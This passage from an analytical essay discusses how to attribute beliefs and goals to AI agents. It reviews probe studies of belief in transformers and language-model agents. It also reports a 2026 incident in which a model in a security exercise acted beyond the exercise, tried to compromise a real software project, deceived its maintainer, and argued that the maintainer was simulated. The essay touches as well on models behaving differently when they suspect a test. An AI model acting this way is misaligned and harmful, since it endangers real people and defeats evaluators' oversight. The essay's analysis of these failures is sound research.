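The method also assumes that the robot is pursuing the goal it was given. A robot that wanted to fail would always choose the less likely half. It would push first from the lowest values of k, and the algorithm would put p at 0.05. The observer couldn't detect this mistake from the answers alone, and would have to let the robot carry out its goals and count how often it succeeded. Giving an agent goals therefore removes the uncertainty about what it wants only if there is separate evidence that it pursues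 them. The method can't be used at all on a system with one fixed goal.

### A minimal model for every optimal predictor

These procedures recover probabilities only for states that the observer has named in advance. Observers who make the same predictions may still disagree about which hidden states to name. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) proves that such disagreements disappear once we remove distinctions that don't affect predictions.

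Two histories of actions and sensor values are equivalent if, for every possible sequence of future actions, they give the same probabilities for all future sensor values. The groups of equivalent histories are the states of a machine called the ε-transducer. Suppose a model predicts optimally and its states depend only on the past, as in a model that tracks exact Bayesian beliefs. Merging the states that lead to the same predictions always produces the ε-transducer, apart from the names of its states.

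Suppose one observer describes the door as either open or shut, and another describes it as open, latched or swollen with damp. A push opens a latched door as often as a swollen one, and the camera can't tell them apart. The second observer distinguishes a belief with probabilities of 0.5 for open, 0.4 for latched and 0.1 for swollen from one with the last two values swapped. Both beliefs lead to the same predictions whatever the robot does next, so they merge into a single state, which corresponds to the first observer's belief of 0.5 that the door is open.

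We cannot use the theorem to reconcile attributions that imply different predictions. For example, the Beta and two-coin interpretations of the counting machine give different chances of another +1, so at most one of them can be optimal for a given source of inputs. The ε-transducer describes what an optimal predictor could learn from its actions and sensor values, so an observer needs separate evidence that a particular agent has learned it.

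## What do these methods show about language-model agents?

Researchers can record a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and look in them for a learned model of the world. The clearest results come from networks that only predict. When a model also acts, it is harder to tell how a belief found in its activations relates to its actions.

### Belief geometry in networks that only predict

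In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a hidden state that changes at random and produces a symbol at each step. Theirs had three hidden states, each with a different most likely symbol. In one version, the state stayed the same from one step to the next with probability 0.7 and produced its most likely symbol with probability 0.6. The network received only the symbols as input.

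An ideal predictor would keep a belief about the three hidden states. Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues reduced the network's final activations to a few dimensions and found nearly the same pattern, as Shai and colleagues had in earlier work. The correspondence between activations and points in the triangle is an interpretation map.

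The paper's new finding is how the network computes these beliefs. Exact filtering works through the symbols one at a time, because each update starts from the previous belief. A transformer processes all the symbols in parallel, and its attention mechanism can only add up separate contributions from them. According to the paper's theory, each earlier symbol therefore shifts the belief by the amount it would have shifted it alone, and in the version above this shift is multiplied by 0.55 for every step back. After one A, the sum and exact filtering both give state A a probability of 0.6. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, but the correct belief levels off at about 0.82. The activations just after attention have the geometry of these sums, and the next stage of the network brings them close to the geometry of the exact beliefs. An observer who read the beliefs just after attention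 would conclude that the network updates incorrectly.

These networks don't affect what they see, so the attributed model κ doesn't need to include actions. The researchers also built the hidden process themselves, so they knew which beliefs to look for. Nobody has such a process for ordinary text.

### Splitting a bad move into two parts

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, cross a nine-by-nine grid, collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model received the whole grid as text and a note saying whether it had the key. It reasoned in writing and then moved up, down, left or right. The study covers 200 attempts with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the researchers also had the model choose each move without reasoning first.

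They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are classifiers that guess the agent's position, the key and the door from the activations. The guesses combine into a belief b over 142 possible states. For the model's values, they used a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which gives each state h a number g(h) such that moves into higher-valued states are more likely. Every move has a fixed result, next(h, a), so they could compare the chosen move a with the alternatives:

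R = maxₐ′ Σₕ b(h) · g(next(h, a′)) − Σₕ b(h) · g(next(h, a))

I = Σₕ b(h) · maxₐ′ g(next(h, a′)) − maxₐ′ Σₕ b(h) · g(next(h, a′))

R, the belief-action gap, is the difference in expected value between the best move for the agent's belief and the move it chose. I, the value of information, is the average gain from learning the exact state before moving. Their sum is the expected regret. In an invented example from the paper, moving right has an expected value of 2.47, moving up has 3.95, and learning the position before moving raises the expected value to 5.34. If the agent moves right, R is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48 and I is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39.

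The table gives the averages for all decisions, and for 762 decisions in states that the probes had not seen in training:

| Quantity | All, before reasoning | All, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
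| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After the model reasoned, its moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that this improvement was not simply due to the model having a sharper estimate of its state.

### How much the gap can tell us

The whole grid was always in view, so a correct belief would have been certain at every step. Yet in unseen states, the probes found the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Because the model could reread the grid whenever it needed to, the less precise decoded belief after reasoning may mean only that the last few words of reasoning carry less information about the position.

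The inferred values are a weaker point. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves in unseen states before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among four moves would get 25%. A small R means the moves agree with values the researchers inferred from moves of the same kind. If the values could also depend on the move itself, they would fit any behaviour and R would be zero, as with the goal of doing whatever one does. R therefore partly measures how well a simple value function describes the model. The values before and after reasoning also come from separate fits, which may not share a scale, so some of the fall in R from 0.467 to 0.268 may reflect the change of values.

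A control experiment supports the idea that the model had useful information it did not act on. In a related grid with four rooms, the researchers fitted the same kind of value function to the best moves instead of the model's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contained enough information to rank the moves well. But a probe shows only that information is present, not whether the network uses it.

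Asking the model directly gave different results from using the probes. In 15 states, the model correctly answered every question about which neighbouring cells were blocked, while the probes' accuracy before reasoning ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. For three decisions that the researchers picked because the model had walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. But the answers came from a separate run of the model, so they may draw on information that it did not use when it moved.

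The model also received no record of earlier steps, so the experiment cannot show whether the model's beliefs change correctly after an action, which is what the influenced filtering equation tests.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately, to see when it settled on one. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. At each point, they also asked the model six questions about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. The model was therefore rarely correcting a mistake about these six facts when it changed its preferred move, but it might have been correcting a mistake about the route, which the questions did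 not cover.

The researchers then combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the substituted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made for that grid. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

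Adding a single sentence often changed the model's preferred move. When the sentence claimed that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations did much less. Okcu and colleagues chose a place in the network where they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Pushing the activations there towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations for the last twelve words or word fragments of reasoning with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the model ignores these activations, since other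 edits might work. But being able to read a quantity off the activations is not enough to show that it controls the action.

### Belief inertia

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that have to keep track of a hidden state while doing household tasks in text-based simulations. An agent might see a knife on a table and then write that it still needed to find a knife.

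The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. In each case, they turned the ignored fact into a yes-or-no question and compared the model's scores for the two answers, subtracting the bias it showed towards either answer when given no history. They asked the question before the agent's latest action, after the action but before its result, and after the result.

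At first the model had no strong belief either way. After the action, it had a strong but incorrect one. The observation then moved the belief slightly in the right direction, but on average it remained wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. In Bayesian filtering terms, the model makes a confident prediction and then barely corrects it. A robot with the same fault would push the door, assign probability 0.9 to the door being open, detect no draft, and stay near 0.9 when the probability should fall to 0.529.

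The researchers selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so the result does not show how common this fault is. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, the measured beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded much more often. The agents could evidently use the information in that form, which suggests that the error in these cases arose when they failed to take it from the observation. But the description may also have included facts other than the one the agents had missed, so the improvement may not come only from correcting that one belief.

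Wang and colleagues also had agents write down what they expected, compare it with the observation, and then write an updated belief. This helped in every setting they tested. On unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory, it raised the success rate of one small model trained by reinforcement learning from 52.8% to 70.8%. For the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, which already reasoned before acting, success on unfamiliar household tasks rose only from 47.6% to 49.8%. The method does not cleanly separate prediction from correction, because in the paper's formula the model already has the new observation when it writes down its expectation.

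### A history is not a belief

A language-model agent usually receives its past actions and observations as one long text. The exact belief can be calculated from this history, but *Belief-State Engine* argues that a policy based on the history need not depend on the belief.

In the tiger problem, hearing "left" and hearing "left, right, left" both give a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. A policy that depends only on the belief must choose the same action, or assign the same probabilities to actions, in both cases. A language model might act differently in the two cases because the two texts differ in length and order.

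Checking the consistency equation cannot reveal this. Let the internal state m be the complete text so far, including every action and sensor value. An observer can choose any model κ and any starting belief, calculate the exact belief for each possible text, and call the result ψ. The equation then holds automatically, because no two histories lead to the same state. The same is true of the robot that logs every camera reading. Consistency therefore rules out almost nothing if a system keeps its whole history, and the evidence for one attributed belief over another has to come from what the system does.

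The Belief-State Engine is a separate program that does the Bayesian filtering and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities. In its test on the tiger problem, the reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the wrong one, and −1 for listening. After one sound, opening a door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the model should listen again. After two matching sounds, the expected reward is about 6.7.

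The tests used the older model GPT-4o. Given only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately in all 40 episodes and was right in 32. When told to keep track of its belief in words, it did exactly the same. When given the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and was right in 38 episodes.

This supports the argument only weakly. The difference is six episodes, and in a separate run of 25 the same set-up was right 21 times. Every belief recorded for the model that wrote in words was exactly even odds. The scoring also assigned even odds to any summary it couldn't parse, so we can't tell whether the model formed no belief or the scoring missed it. Because of cost, the researchers compared the engine with only these two of the six rival methods they had planned to test.

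A second task, about a simulated computer network with 64 hidden states, allowed a direct check of whether the model acted alike after different histories that led to the same exact belief. The version that wrote its belief in words was the least consistent. The version that saw only the latest observation was the most consistent, although it had no memory in which to keep a belief. A policy that depends only on the belief must pass this test, but a system can also pass it by ignoring its history.

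### Mistaken belief or wrong goal?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

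The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". It may have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, or it may have wanted to complete the task and cared too little about harming somebody. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the Institute was still unsure to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

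This is the same problem as with the monkey and the box. Suppose the model assigns probability p to the maintainer being a real person outside the exercise, completing the task is worth 1 to it, and harming a real person is worth −c. It attacks if p · c is below 1. A model with p = 0.05 and c = 10 attacks, and so does one with p = 0.95 and c = 0.5. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to raise p without changing c.

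Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for the Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise, or let it continue while another program simulated the results of its actions.

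After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. If its answers reveal the belief behind its actions, a mistaken belief cannot explain the attacks, because they continued after the belief changed. The model would instead have to put little weight on the harm.

That inference depends on whether the model uses the same belief when it answers and when it acts. The model that walked into walls could answer questions about them correctly, and Wang and colleagues' agents ignored evidence while pursuing a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but testing this would require details of the training that they did not examine. Mythos 5 might therefore have acted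 on an outdated belief about the maintainer, or on no belief about the maintainer. In many of the attacks, its written reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people.

The researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model could therefore change course, and an order affected it far more than evidence of harm did. We would expect this from a model that cares about instructions and not about harm. We would also expect it from a model that fails to use evidence about the maintainer while acting, because the order applies whether or not the maintainer is real.

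When the model did discuss who the maintainer was, its mistakes all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This was true of all 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues listed. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model they tested. They interpret this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that permits what it was already trying to do. If so, the goal partly produced the mistaken belief, and the two are not competing explanations of the attack.

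One weakness of the replays is that they all used a simulated maintainer, whereas the maintainer in the original July incident was real. A model that suspected a simulation was therefore right, regardless of the edited summary. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also mention one in real use.

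Anthropic's assessment calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This judgement of how the model treated the maintainer is easier to defend if the model believed the maintainer was a person, but it does not show how much weight the model gave to that possibility. The case for a mistaken belief is stronger in four other incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In these incidents, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The instructions are an obvious source of the false belief, although the model might still have noticed evidence against it.

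Other models also acted against their own answers, as Mythos 5 did. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it was more aware that somebody might be testing its alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because of this awareness. The improved behaviour therefore also supports more than one attribution.

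### What to fix before reading a belief off a model

An observer has to decide what counts as part of the agent before using this evidence to attribute a particular belief to it. If the agent is only the trained network, its weights stay the same throughout a task, so it has a single internal state and its attributed belief cannot change. If the agent also includes the text in its context, that text is its memory, and Okcu and colleagues changed m itself when they changed the reasoning. This may be why their changes had such large effects, since editing a few activations leaves the rest of the text in place for the model to reread.

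A summary makes the memory smaller, so the consistency equation again places some constraint on the model's beliefs, because two histories that lead to the same summary must lead to the same belief. The Institute edited this memory directly, so its edits show what the model does in an altered state, not whether it would have reached that state by itself. A model that writes its own summaries and tends to overlook inconvenient evidence might never have recorded the 16 facts.

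Tools raise the same problem of where to draw the agent's boundary. A file of notes is part of the agent's memory if the boundary includes it, and part of the hidden environment otherwise. Similarly, a language model combined with the Belief-State Engine has exact beliefs by design, but if the engine is outside the boundary, the agent is only the language model, a policy without memory that uses the engine as a very good sensor.

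The observer must also specify which of the model's outputs count as actions. In the grid experiment, the actions were the four moves, but the model also outputs its reasoning, which changes what it does next, and its answers to questions. The observer cannot simply treat an answer as a measurement of the model's belief, because the model may choose the answer for reasons other than accuracy and because the question adds to the model's context.

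The attributed model also has to include the agent's choice of actions. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes checking an agent's beliefs, forecasts, actions and results separately, which would help locate a failure. But in Dixon's equations, the hidden state changes the same way whatever the agent does. This may be acceptable for the paper's example of an investor whose trades are too small to move the market, but it would not work for a robot that pushes doors or an agent whose messages change how somebody responds.

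The results also depend on how the hidden variable is defined. Dixon's investor assigned persistently high probability to a market "crisis" while the markets did fairly well. Dixon suggests that the label had come to cover several kinds of uncertainty, such as fear of recession and geopolitical trouble, so a high probability need not have meant that the agent expected a crisis. In the Institute's study, only three models, instead of six, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A model can also think that a website is real and the person on it is not. In one replay, Mythos 5 wrote "it's public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged".

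Finally, the observer needs an update rule, which means choosing κ as well as applying Bayes' rule. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues call this invalid because a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In their model, the file is equally likely either way and should leave the odds unchanged. But suppose Mythos 5 assumed that nine in ten invented maintainers have such a file and only three in ten real ones do. The file should then triple the odds that the maintainer was invented, so the same inference is wrong under one model and correct under the other. An observer who chooses κ after reading the reasoning can excuse any error this way. The observer therefore has to fix κ beforehand and apply it both when the evidence favours stopping and when it favours going on.
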